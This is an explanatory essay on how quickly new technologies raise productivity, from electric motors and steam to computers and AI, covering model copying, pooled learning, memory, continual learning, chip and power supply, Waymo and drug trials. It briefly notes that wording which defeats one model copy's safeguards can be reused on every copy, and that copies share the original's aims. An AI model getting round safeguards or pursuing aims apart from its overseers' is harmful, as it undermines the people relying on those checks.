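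Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, and manufacturers began using electric motors in the following years. At first, many replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the same shafts, belts and building. Baily and colleagues note that carrying power by wire wasted less energy than carrying it by belt, except in very simple arrangements. But a factory that used a motor to drive its old central shaft still had most of the belts, so it gained little.

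Group drive came next, in which a medium-sized motor turned a short shaft that served a group of machines. Owners could shut down one group without stopping the others, and could remove the longest shafts. It suited existing factories because owners could add motors one department at a time and keep the machines they already had.

The largest change came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Without shafts overhead, a factory no longer needed several floors or such heavy frames. Manufacturers could build on a single level, let in daylight through the roof and move heavy parts by overhead crane. They could arrange machines in the order materials passed through them, and rearrange them when the product changed. A worker could stop one machine, or run it at a different speed, without affecting the others.

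Devine's and David's figures, rounded here, show how long this took.

| Year | Share of factory drive power that was electric | Common arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | Steam engine or large motor turning a central shaft |
| 1909 | about 25% | Group drive spreading |
| 1919 | just over 50% | Group drive, with unit drive in newer plants |
| 1929 | about 80% | Unit drive widespread |

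Electrification's effect on productivity came late. In American manufacturing, output per combined unit of labour and capital grew by only about 0.3% a year between 1909 and 1919, while electricity's share of power doubled. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. The boom started about forty years after Edison's power station opened.

David gives several reasons why factories were slow to electrify. A steam-powered factory could run for decades, and its owner would have lost money by demolishing a building that still worked. New industries such as tobacco and electrical machinery, which were building plants anyway, electrified sooner. Electricity was also expensive until utilities built large regional power stations, and its price fell relative to other goods after about 1914. Architects and engineers had to learn how to design electric factories, and at first they had few to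 copy.

The productivity boom of the 1920s also had other causes. Mass immigration ended during the First World War and wages rose, which gave manufacturers more reason to save labour. Assembly lines spread in the same years. David found that industries which added more electric motor capacity had larger increases in productivity growth, and he calculated that the added capacity could account for about half of the acceleration in the 1920s. This is a statistical association, and the firms that bought the most motors may also have been the best managed.

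### Steam's small early effect

Steam engines took even longer to affect British growth. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam added less than 0.05 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker before 1830. Even at 0.05 points a year, steam would have raised output per worker by only about 1.5% over thirty years. It added about 0.2 points a year between 1830 and 1850, and about 0.4 between 1850 and 1870.

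One reason, Kishtainy explains, is that the industries using steam were at first a small part of the economy. As a rough illustration, an industry that produces 2% of national output and raises its productivity by 5% a year adds only 0.1 percentage points to national growth. Steam would have needed to reach industries producing 20% of output for the same improvement to add a full percentage point.

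Cost also slowed the spread of steam power. By Crafts's figures, the annual cost of a unit of steam power was about the same in 1830 as in 1800, then fell by more than half by 1870 as engineers built high-pressure engines that burned less coal. Until the cost fell, many mill owners with a good river had little reason to replace their water wheels. As steam became cheaper, more of them found it worth switching, and railways and steamships used engines for work that a water wheel could not do. Steam power also brought more workers into factories, which meant new buildings, working hours and towns.

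Crafts compared steam's record with that of information technology in the United States and found that computers had raised productivity much sooner. Between 1974 and 1990, computers added roughly 0.7 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker, more than steam had contributed in its best decades. Yet economists at the time were asking why computers had done so little.

### Computers and the productivity J-curve

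In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour grew by almost 3% a year from the late 1940s to 1973, but by only about 1.5% a year from then until 1995, while firms filled their offices with computers. This puzzle became known as the Solow paradox. Growth then returned to nearly 3% a year for about a decade.

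Crafts's estimates remove some of the mystery. Computers were contributing a lot to growth for such a young technology, but other sources of growth had weakened, and computers were still a small part of firms' equipment. Statisticians also find it hard to measure output in services, such as banking, that bought many of the computers. In his 1990 paper, David suggested that firms were also at the stage factories had reached around 1900, when owners had installed motors but had not yet redesigned the work.

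Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned this idea into a model they call the productivity J-curve. A firm that buys computers also has to train its staff, clean up its records and redesign its procedures. This work creates lasting value, as building a warehouse does, but national accounts count the warehouse as investment and leave out most of the redesigned procedures. While the work is under way, the statistics include the hours people spend on it but not its results. Later, the statistics include the extra sales from the new procedures but not the investment that made them possible.

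A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each of whom produces one unit of goods a year. In years 1 and 2, it assigns ten workers to redesign its procedures around a new computer system. Five continue in year 3, and everyone makes goods again in year 4. Each worker-year of redesign counts as one unit of investment and adds 0.4 units a year to the output of goods from the following year.

| Year | Workers making goods | Extra goods from earlier redesign | Measured output | Unmeasured investment | Full output |
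|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 4 | 94 | 10 | 104 |
| 3 | 95 | 8 | 103 | 5 | 108 |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 0 | 110 |

Since the firm employs 100 workers throughout, measured output per worker falls by 10% in year 1 and then climbs from 90 to 110, a 22% rise over three years. On a graph, the dip and the longer rise look roughly like a J. Full output per worker never falls, and rises by only 10% over the same three years. The statistics therefore make the computer system look harmful at first and the recovery look like a sudden boom.

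The bias also affects total factor productivity, the part of growth that remains after economists subtract the contributions of labour and capital. In the example, all ten extra units in year 4 are a return on the 25 units that the firm invested in redesign. An economist who didn't count this investment as capital would credit the whole 10% gain to greater efficiency, whereas counting it would leave no unexplained gain. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson show that, in general, measured productivity growth is too low while unmeasured investment is rising quickly, and too high once that investment slows and firms are benefiting from what they have already built.

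The hidden investment could be much larger than the visible investment. In earlier work with Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang, Brynjolfsson found that each dollar of computer equipment a firm owned was associated with around ten dollars of stock-market value. He attributed most of the difference to new procedures and skills. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used similar estimates to correct the American statistics for unmeasured investment connected with computer hardware and software. They concluded that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures implied.

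That estimate depends on inferring investment from share prices, which also rise when a firm gains market power or when investors become too optimistic. Low productivity after a new technology arrives isn't evidence that a boom will follow, because a firm that spends two years on a redesign will record the same early fall in productivity whether the redesign succeeds or fails.

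## What AI has that earlier machines lacked: copying, shared learning, recall and stored knowledge

Every factory owner who switched to electric motors had to buy the motors and teach workers to use them. Knowledge of how to lay out a plant spread slowly, through visits, trade journals and hired engineers. A trained AI model is a file of numbers that its owner can copy to a thousand data centres, each of which can then run the same model. People who expect AI to spread faster than motors did usually cite this property and three others: copies can pool what they learn, computer files don't fade as memories do, and a new model starts with much of what people have written. Present systems have all four, though often in weaker forms than believers in a very fast takeoff assume.

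### Copying

A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights over weeks or months on many thousands of chips. In most products the weights then stay fixed, and the developer or a user runs the model by loading them onto chips and giving it text to work on. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (2023) calls such a model immortal because its weights can outlast any machine that runs them. A brain's knowledge is mortal in his sense because it depends on the quirks of one set of cells. A younger person can acquire that knowledge only by learning to imitate what the older one says and does, and Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process".

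Copying changes the arithmetic of training:

cost per worker = cost of training ÷ number of copies + cost of running one copy

Suppose it costs $20 million to make a model expert in marine insurance. That works out to $2 million per copy for ten copies, or $2,000 per copy for 10,000. An insurer that wants 10,000 human experts has to pay for 10,000 educations. If enough customers want copies, an AI developer can therefore afford to train a model far more deeply than anyone would train a single employee.

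In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company whose managers and workers are all AIs that can do practically anything a person can. It could run a million copies of its best engineer, or copy a whole team that worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Copies of one chief executive could replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, review every change to the code and answer every customer. Any skill would cost only the computing it used, so Patel expects the firm to spend most on decisions that benefit from extra thought, perhaps $100 billion a year on the chief executive alone. The firm would also make specialised versions of its models for narrower jobs, a process he calls distillation.

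Patel thinks the most profound difference would be in how firms evolve. He quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every market, and answers that companies are made of people, and nobody can copy people. A firm made of software could copy its working habits along with its workers. The copy would include the redesigned procedures that cost firms so much when they installed computers.

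Patel calls the essay casual speculation and is only 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work. The essay also assumes an AI that is already as good as the engineer, and copying multiplies an ability without improving it. Each copy also needs chips to run on. Patel expects the copies to avoid the usual conflict between a company's interests and those of its staff, but that would follow only if the original model's aims matched the company's, because copies share the original's aims as well as its skills. He does expect a worse conflict between AI executives with complete information about the firm and shareholders with almost none.

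### Pooling what the copies learn

Copies of a network can add one another's learning directly. Suppose that many copies start with the same weights and each reads different documents. Each copy works out how it would change every weight to fit what it has read, and all of them then apply the average:

new weight = old weight + (change₁ + change₂ + … + change_N) ÷ N

If a weight is 0.40 and training three copies of a model separately gives changes of +0.03, −0.01 and +0.01, all three copies apply the average and move the weight to 0.41. The copies are then identical again, and each has benefited from documents it wasn't trained on. This works because a given weight does the same job in every copy. No two brains have the same wiring, so a connection strength from one would be useless in another, and people have to pass on what they know through words and examples.

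Copies of an AI model can share what they learn much faster than people can by talking. In a June 2026 podcast interview, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits each time they average their changes. In *Does Biological Intelligence Have Any Advantages Over Digital Intelligence?*, the blogger alexiglad puts human communication at about 39 to 60 bits a second. At that rate, a person would have to talk without a break for about 500 to 800 years to pass on a trillion bits. In the abstract of the University of Bristol's 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton called digital copies "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information".

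However, a bit of weight change carries less useful information than a bit of speech. Many of the trillion bits repeat what other copies have found or make no difference to what the model can do. Averaging, which Hinton calls "very democratic", also dilutes rare lessons. If one copy in a thousand learns something and proposes changing a weight by +0.03, while the rest propose no change, the weight moves by only 0.00003. By contrast, a person who discovers that a supplier has gone bankrupt can tell a thousand colleagues in one short email. Patel seems to recognise this problem, since he expects the central AI of his imagined firm to learn from its copies through written summaries as well as averaging.

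Averaging the copies' weights also requires the copies to stay close to one another. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by two weights, *a* and *b*, and has to return the input unchanged. One copy could learn *a* = *b* = 1 and another *a* = *b* = −1. Both would work perfectly, but their average, *a* = *b* = 0, would return zero for every input. Copies rarely drift that far apart if they start from the same weights and are averaged frequently, but they might if each spent a year learning a different job.

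Developers already pool learning in this way during training, when thousands of chips process different parts of the data and combine the results. Hinton gives this as one reason why chatbots hold thousands of times more knowledge than any one person. Once a model is on sale, its weights usually stay fixed, so a copy helping a lawyer in Osaka learns nothing from one helping a lawyer in Ohio. Its developer may collect records of both conversations and train the next version on them. Patel's example of pooled learning, Tesla's driving software, works similarly. The company trains a model on records from millions of drivers, so every car can benefit from what happened to one, but only when the next version arrives.

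### What a model remembers, and where

An AI system can keep information in the model's weights, in its context window or in files it can search. The context window holds the text the model is currently working on, including the user's instructions, any documents and the conversation so far.

| Where the information is | What the system keeps | How long it lasts | How errors arise |
|---|---|---|---|
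| Weights | A blend of everything in the training text | Until developers retrain the model | The model confuses or invents facts, or has out-of-date ones |
| Context window | The exact text | Until the session ends or newer text pushes it out | The model overlooks or misreads parts of a long text |
| Searchable files | The exact text | Until someone changes or deletes the file | The search misses the right file, or the file is wrong |

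A model's weights cannot hold all of its training text word for word. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Its training text would take up 60 terabytes if it contained 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words, at about four bytes each). The model retains patterns, well-known facts and some passages that appeared many times in the text. Where it lacks a detail, it generates a likely one.

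*Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025) recounts Hinton's description of a gap in the stored knowledge of GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025. He asked it whether Geoffrey Hinton had won a Nobel Prize, and it answered no, although he had won the physics prize in 2024. When he told it to try again, it said he was confusing the Nobel with the Turing Award, a prize in computer science. GPT-5 corrected itself only after searching the web, which put the right answer into its context window.

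A model has the exact text in its context window but may still use it poorly. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an early 2026 interview with the head of the AI developer Anthropic, the interviewer, Patel, says people notice models getting worse at taking in all of a very long text. Amodei replies that this can happen when a developer trains a model on shorter texts than the finished product accepts. He regards longer windows as an engineering problem, since the chips must keep intermediate results for the entire text in memory.

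An AI system keeps stored information intact mainly when that information is in files. Even then, the system has to find the right file, and it may quote last year's price list as if it were current.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The architects of the first electric factories had few examples to study, whereas a model's training data includes a century of published ones. Amodei says a trained model stores more about samurai, baseball and electronic filters than he knows. Facts take up little room in a network. Patel points out that even Llama-7B, a small model by current standards, stores more about particle physics and leaking drains than any non-expert knows. He therefore expects specialised copies to share most of their factual knowledge and to differ mainly in complex skills, which seem to need more of a network's capacity.

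Training text leaves out knowledge that nobody wrote down and data that its owners kept private. A mechanic may hear that a bearing is about to fail without being able to describe the sound. An office manager knows which supplier delivers late and which customer's "maybe" means no. Describing the job of AT&T's telephone operators as "connecting calls" would have left out much of what they did. Private data can be just as hard to get. Patel observes that General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers, or copies of them, and still lack the data from millions of hours of driving that Tesla used to train its software.

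Patel has tried for years to hand parts of his work to language models. When he asks one to pick the best clips from a transcript, it does perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, and he can't help it improve in a way that lasts. His human editors, by contrast, spend months learning his tastes and his audience's. Amodei answers that a sufficiently capable AI could study the earlier episodes, the record of past edits and the audience's comments, and question the staff. He adds that users of Anthropic's coding agent (a model that writes and tests software largely by itself) seldom complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company.

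Patel thinks coding is a special case because a program's existing code already records much of what a new programmer needs to learn. Amodei's answer is strong where such records exist. Other firms could create them by transcribing meetings and writing down the reasons for decisions, but that is itself a complementary investment that staff would have to maintain.

### Is AI a fast learner?

A developer can train a model in months to do work that takes people years to learn, but the model needs far more examples than a person does. Someone who heard speech at 150 words a minute for twelve hours every day would hear about 800 million words in twenty years. A model trained on 10 trillion words reads nearly 13,000 times as many. AlphaZero played tens of millions of games in its few hours of chess practice, more than a person could play in many lifetimes.

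Amodei accepts that people learn from fewer examples and calls the difference a puzzle. He suggests that training takes the place of both human learning and part of evolution, since a network starts with random weights, unlike a baby's brain. Patel raises the objection that if models could learn as people do, developers wouldn't need to build practice environments to teach them to use a spreadsheet or a web browser. He associates this objection with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the method of training by trial and reward. Amodei replies that these environments are meant to teach general skill, which the model can then apply to programs it has never practised on.

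The need for so many examples does little harm where examples are plentiful, as in public text, or where a computer can generate them, as in chess. The developer pays for the training once, and every copy benefits. Needing many examples is a much greater handicap with a new machine, a rare disease or the habits of one firm's customers, where there may be only a few dozen cases.

Models can learn from far fewer examples in the context window than in training. A model shown a handful of correctly completed forms will often complete the next one correctly. A window of a million tokens holds roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. Amodei compares learning in the context window to human learning on the job, but "a little weaker and a little short term". The session doesn't change the model's weights, so the next session starts without the lesson unless someone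 has saved it.

### Learning on the job in late 2026

Continual learning means improving with experience without losing earlier abilities. The obvious method is to keep adjusting a model's weights after deployment. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task damages performance on old ones. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an update that helps with the new task can disturb network features that earlier tasks depend on.

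One remedy is to penalise changes to weights that matter for earlier work. Take a single weight, *w*, that should be 1 for the old task and 3 for the new one. The training process then looks for the value that minimises

(*w* − 3)² + λ(*w* − 1)²

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The best value is (3 + λ) ÷ (1 + λ). With no penalty, *w* moves to 3 and the old skill goes. With λ at 9, *w* stops at 1.2, so the model keeps most of the old skill and learns little of the new one. A real network has billions of weights and can often find settings that suit both tasks, so the conflict is less severe, but it doesn't vanish.

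Hou and colleagues describe experiments in which repeated training on new tasks weakened models' reasoning and reading comprehension, and others in which it eroded their ability to follow instructions and their safety training. They also report partial remedies. One team updated models of up to 10 billion weights with almost no loss by mixing some of the original text into the new material. Another found that some of the apparent forgetting could be reversed, because the model still had the knowledge but had stopped applying it properly. *TSRL* (2026) cites evidence that models forget less when they learn from their own attempts, through reinforcement learning, than when they imitate others' examples.

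Many researchers now leave the model's weights unchanged and have the agent keep notes. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) studies an approach in which a coding agent that has fixed one kind of bug writes down how to do it, revises the note after feedback, and looks it up when a similar bug appears. The agent has to judge which tasks each note applies to. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) also favours keeping the knowledge outside the model, because retraining is expensive, can make the model forget what it learned earlier, and is hard to undo after a mistake. Even so, according to that paper, current agents "cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments".

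*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on 120 professional tasks, each a series of five connected assignments. In one, the agent lists the bug fixes that a company's chip design lacks, uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, and eventually writes a notice for customers. The agents keep their notes from one assignment to the next, but their weights stay fixed. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 running in its Claude Code program, passed 47.7% of the assignments and all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure. Developers have since released stronger models.

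The scoring makes these results look worse than they are. An agent must satisfy every item on a checklist that averages 27 items, and if it fails one assignment, all the later ones in that task count as failures. An agent that passed three assignments in four would complete only about 24% of the tasks, since 0.75⁵ is 0.237. The scores also don't measure how much the notes helped, which would require a second run in which the agents lost their notes between tasks. The software around the model made a large difference. The same six models passed an average of 28.2% of assignments with one program managing their tools and notes, and 16.8% with another.

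Continual learning is already useful in narrow settings. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) studied models that predict maintenance needs at Bosch, using five years of data on 25 product configurations. Factories like these produce too much sensor data to keep it all and retrain from scratch each time. Methods that learned each new configuration while preserving earlier knowledge cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives.

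Experts disagree about how soon there will be a general solution to continual learning. Sutton described it in September 2025 as something "we don't yet have", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025). He has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, and Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* quotes him as calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Amodei said in early 2026 that there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, and that AI could earn trillions of dollars without it. Both men have a commercial interest in optimism. Even agents that only keep notes would have an advantage over people, because a firm can give a useful note to every copy at once.

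### When every copy makes the same mistake

Copies of a model share its errors, so their answers are not independent. Every copy of GPT-5 had the same faulty information about Hinton's prizes, and anyone who checked one copy's answer by asking another could easily have got the same error twice.

Suppose a reviewer misses 5% of the faults in a set of contracts, and a second reviewer with the same record checks them again. The chance that both miss a fault is

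*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share that each one misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the reviewers err independently, ρ is 0 and they both miss only 0.25% of the faults. If ρ is 0.6, they both miss 3.1%, and the second review catches only 38% of what the first one missed instead of 95%. Copies don't always err together, since developers usually build some randomness into a model's choice of words, and different instructions can lead copies to different answers. But two copies with the same instructions and the same contract are likely to have much in common.

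Copies of a model can also all make the same mistake at once. If 1,000 clerks each have an independent 1% chance of misreading a new tax form, about ten will misread it, and almost never more than twenty. If 1,000 copies of a model share a single 1% chance of misreading it, there is a 99% chance of no mistakes and a 1% chance of a thousand. The average is ten in both cases, but a firm can correct ten mistakes far more easily than a thousand. Similarly, an attacker who finds wording that defeats one copy's safeguards can try it on all the others.

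American corn growers suffered a failure of this kind in 1970. About 85% of their hybrid corn carried the same inherited trait, which saved seed companies labour. A fungus that thrived on plants with that trait destroyed about 15% of the national crop.

Patel sees a related danger in a giant firm run by a single mind, whose plans could drift from what customers want. He expects competition and the prospect of losses to limit this drift. A firm could also use models from several developers, but those models learn from much of the same public text and so share some errors. The firm also couldn't average the weights of different networks, so it would lose some of the benefit of pooled learning. A developer can correct a shared fault once and send new weights to every copy, which is much quicker than retraining a thousand clerks. But someone has to notice the fault first, and checking one copy's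 work with another may not reveal it.

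## What copying does not multiply: chips, power, machines and permission

A firm can copy its best AI engineer a thousand times, but it needs enough chips to run the copies. A firm that uses AI to drive taxis or test drugs also needs cars or patients, and usually a regulator's consent. People who expect a general AI to act everywhere at once tend to overlook these requirements. For office work, though, the supply of chips limits AI less than it seems to.

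### How many AI workers the world's chips could run

A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token takes a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic. The number of AI workers that a stock of chips can run at once is therefore

usable operations per second ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second per worker)

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can in theory perform 1,979 trillion operations a second, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips and money going into AI. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that chips serving a model to customers achieve only about 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed, and that GPT-5 needs 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token. At 10% of full speed and 300 billion operations per token, an H100 produces about 660 tokens a second. If an AI worker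 needs 35 tokens a second, or about a million in an eight-hour day, one chip can run about 19 workers.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) roughly estimates that chips equal to about 16 million H100s were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, and allowing three months between sale and use, the total will reach about 40 million by the end of 2026. If developers keep half of that for research and training, the other 20 million could run about 380 million AI workers, compared with about 100 million human knowledge workers in the United States.

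Each assumption could be far out, so the table repeats the calculation with the ends of Epoch AI's ranges.

| | Cautious | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of theoretical speed achieved | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Operations per token | 600 billion | 300 billion | 100 billion |
| Tokens per second to match one worker | 278 | 35 | 8.3 |
| Workers per H100-equivalent | 0.6 | 19 | 710 |
| Workers on 20 million H100-equivalents | 12 million | 380 million | 14 billion |

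The largest uncertainty is how many tokens equal one person's work. A person thinks at around 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in a working day, or 8.3 a second. But on some software tasks, GPT-5 used up to a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, or 278 tokens for each second the person would have worked.

The middle column is probably too high for the best current models. Agents read far more text than they write, and with long texts a chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory instead of calculating. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates, from the number of agents each chip could serve, that the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run enough top-tier agents to match the hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Each agent would run all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times a 40-hour work week,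 so only about 33 million to 170 million agents would be running at any moment. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient Chinese model.

A single company could also run a very large AI workforce. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. They divide this by the 500,000 tokens that models used in tests on up to eight hours of AI research. The result is the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million, while leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers.

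The formula above also gives a result within Chan and colleagues' range. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and used roughly half to serve its models, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At 19 workers per chip, that half could run about 16 million workers at once, who would complete about 49 million eight-hour shifts a day.

All these figures depend on AI being able to do the work at about the running cost of current models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which Kelly Hong gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard she would expect of an employee.

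If a model did meet that standard, its developer could load the new weights onto the chips that had been running the old model, without waiting for new chips. Tens or hundreds of millions of AI workers could then be available within weeks. For work done entirely on a computer, a sudden arrival everywhere is therefore still plausible, at least on the supply side.

AI companies could run short of paying customers before they run short of chips. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the new computing power served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if their revenue keeps growing fivefold every year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

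### Adding to the stock

The supply of chips limits how many AI workers can run at once, and companies are already buying more chips at a pace with few precedents. Epoch AI estimates that annual spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. Even so, the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the early months of the year.

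Memory is the scarcest part of the AI chip supply. AI chips hold a model's weights and intermediate results in high-bandwidth memory, which is fast and expensive. Li and Bye treat shipments of this memory as the limit on how many AI chips manufacturers can produce. The shortage has spread to other products. The market research firm IDC estimates that AI orders and supply agreements take about half of the available memory capacity (Android Authority, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*). IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise by about 29% in 2026.

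The chips also need electricity. In January 2026 the world's AI chips drew more than 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's newer GB200 does the work of 2.53 H100s and draws about 2,090 watts, including its share of the surrounding equipment. Adding a million H100-equivalents in GB200s would therefore take about 0.8 gigawatts. If 2026 sales reach 30 million H100-equivalents, as the growth rate above implies, the new chips will need about 25 gigawatts, roughly five times what New York City uses.

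CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, needed about three months to install them in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. Buildings take longer, commonly a year or more, although Elon Musk's company xAI opened its first large data centre in 122 days in 2024 by using an empty factory. New power supplies can take longer still. American power plants that began operating in 2023 had typically applied to join the grid about five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Data centre owners can avoid part of that wait by generating power on site, but then they have to wait for gas turbines.

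Long lead times don't prevent fast growth if companies order early. OpenAI's computing capacity went from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 a year after that. Lead times matter most when something unexpected happens. If a much better model suddenly raised demand tenfold, the extra data centres would open years later, and until then customers would compete for the chips already running.

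Better software and chip design also help each chip run more agents. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, as Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

The leading developers have so far grown faster than chip production by taking a larger share of the chips. OpenAI has quadrupled its computing power each year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the total at the end of that year. If they start at 20% and keep quadrupling while the total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling every year would then require companies to more than double their spending annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be possible only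 if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. A chip shortage could also slow AI research, because the experiments that improve AI run on the same chips.

### Driverless cars

Driving software is as easy to copy as a chatbot, but each copy needs a car and permission to use the road. In 2009, Google began the self-driving project that became the company Waymo. The table shows when Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the general public in each of its first five areas.

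| Area | Open to the general public |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | October 2020 |
| San Francisco | June 2024 |
| Los Angeles | November 2024 |
| Austin | March 2025 |
| Atlanta | June 2025 |

Waymo took eleven years to open in its first area, almost four more to open in its second, and one more to open in the next three. By November 2026 it had 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, so it had added one about every two months since Atlanta, its fifth. It was giving more than half a million rides a week. At 20 rides per car per day, that would take only about 3,600 cars, in a country with more than 280 million vehicles.

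Most of the early delay was technical. Arizona had some of the lightest rules in the United States, and Google's parent company could afford as many cars as it wanted. Yet Waymo did not open driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix until 2020, because either the software was not good enough or Waymo could not yet show that it was. Each round of improvement needed time on real roads, which is the slow loop that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

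Physical needs have mattered more to Waymo since its software became good enough. Before it can serve a new city, Waymo has to fit out cars with sensors and computers, map the streets in detail, and find depots where staff can charge, clean and repair the fleet. None of this takes decades, but Waymo has to repeat it for every city, and the software helps little. Waymo still opened later cities much faster than the first two, partly because it could copy software it had already trained.

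Regulators can also withdraw permission. Waymo began carrying riders on freeways in November 2025 and a year later had extended the service to five of its 13 areas. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The order applied to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, 2026, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*).

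California imposed the restriction because of a technical fault. The order didn't apply in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, but Waymo stopped freeway rides there too because its cars in every city were running much the same software. It was the company's second halt to freeway rides in 2026. Rides on city streets continued.

Waymo's overall safety record is good. By the company's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles (Fortune, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo also says no one was hurt in the incidents behind the ban. But an average over all those miles, many of them on city streets, is weak evidence of how a car will behave when workers have closed a freeway lane. A regulator that sees the same mistake several times has reason to act even if the average is excellent.

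### Drugs and vaccines

An AI might design a promising drug in an afternoon, but people would still have to take it before anyone knew whether it worked. Developers normally test a new drug in three phases. Phase 1 tests safety and dosage in a few dozen people. Phase 2 tests for signs of benefit in up to several hundred. Phase 3 compares the drug with an existing treatment or a placebo in hundreds or thousands of patients, and usually lasts one to four years.

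The disease itself sets part of that time:

length of a trial = time to recruit patients + time to follow the last one

Suppose a trial must follow 1,500 patients for two years each to test whether a drug prevents relapses. If hospitals recruit 100 patients a month, recruitment takes 15 months and the whole trial takes 39. Recruiting three times as fast would cut the total to 29 months. However intelligently the drug was designed, the trial would still take at least 24 months, unless researchers found an early measure, such as a blood test, that reliably predicted relapse and regulators accepted it.

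AI could still considerably increase the number of new drugs, even if each one took years. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so an AI whose candidates succeeded half the time would produce five times as many medicines from the same number of trials.

In an emergency, the minimum is much shorter. Moderna gave its Covid-19 vaccine to the first trial volunteer in March 2020, and American regulators authorised it nine months later. The trial phases overlapped, the government paid for manufacturing before the results were in, and the virus was so common that researchers soon had enough infections to compare the vaccinated and placebo groups. But Chan and colleagues point out that someone has to make vaccines, distribute them and give them to people one at a time. It took until late 2021 for half the world's population to get a first dose.

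### Machines that build machines

All these limits could loosen if AI can also do the physical work. Chips, power stations, cars and vaccine factories are scarce partly because people have to build them, and the supply of workers grows slowly. If robots run by AI could build factories, and those factories could build more robots, physical production could grow as fast as the robots and factories could replicate. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, and others call this an industrial explosion.

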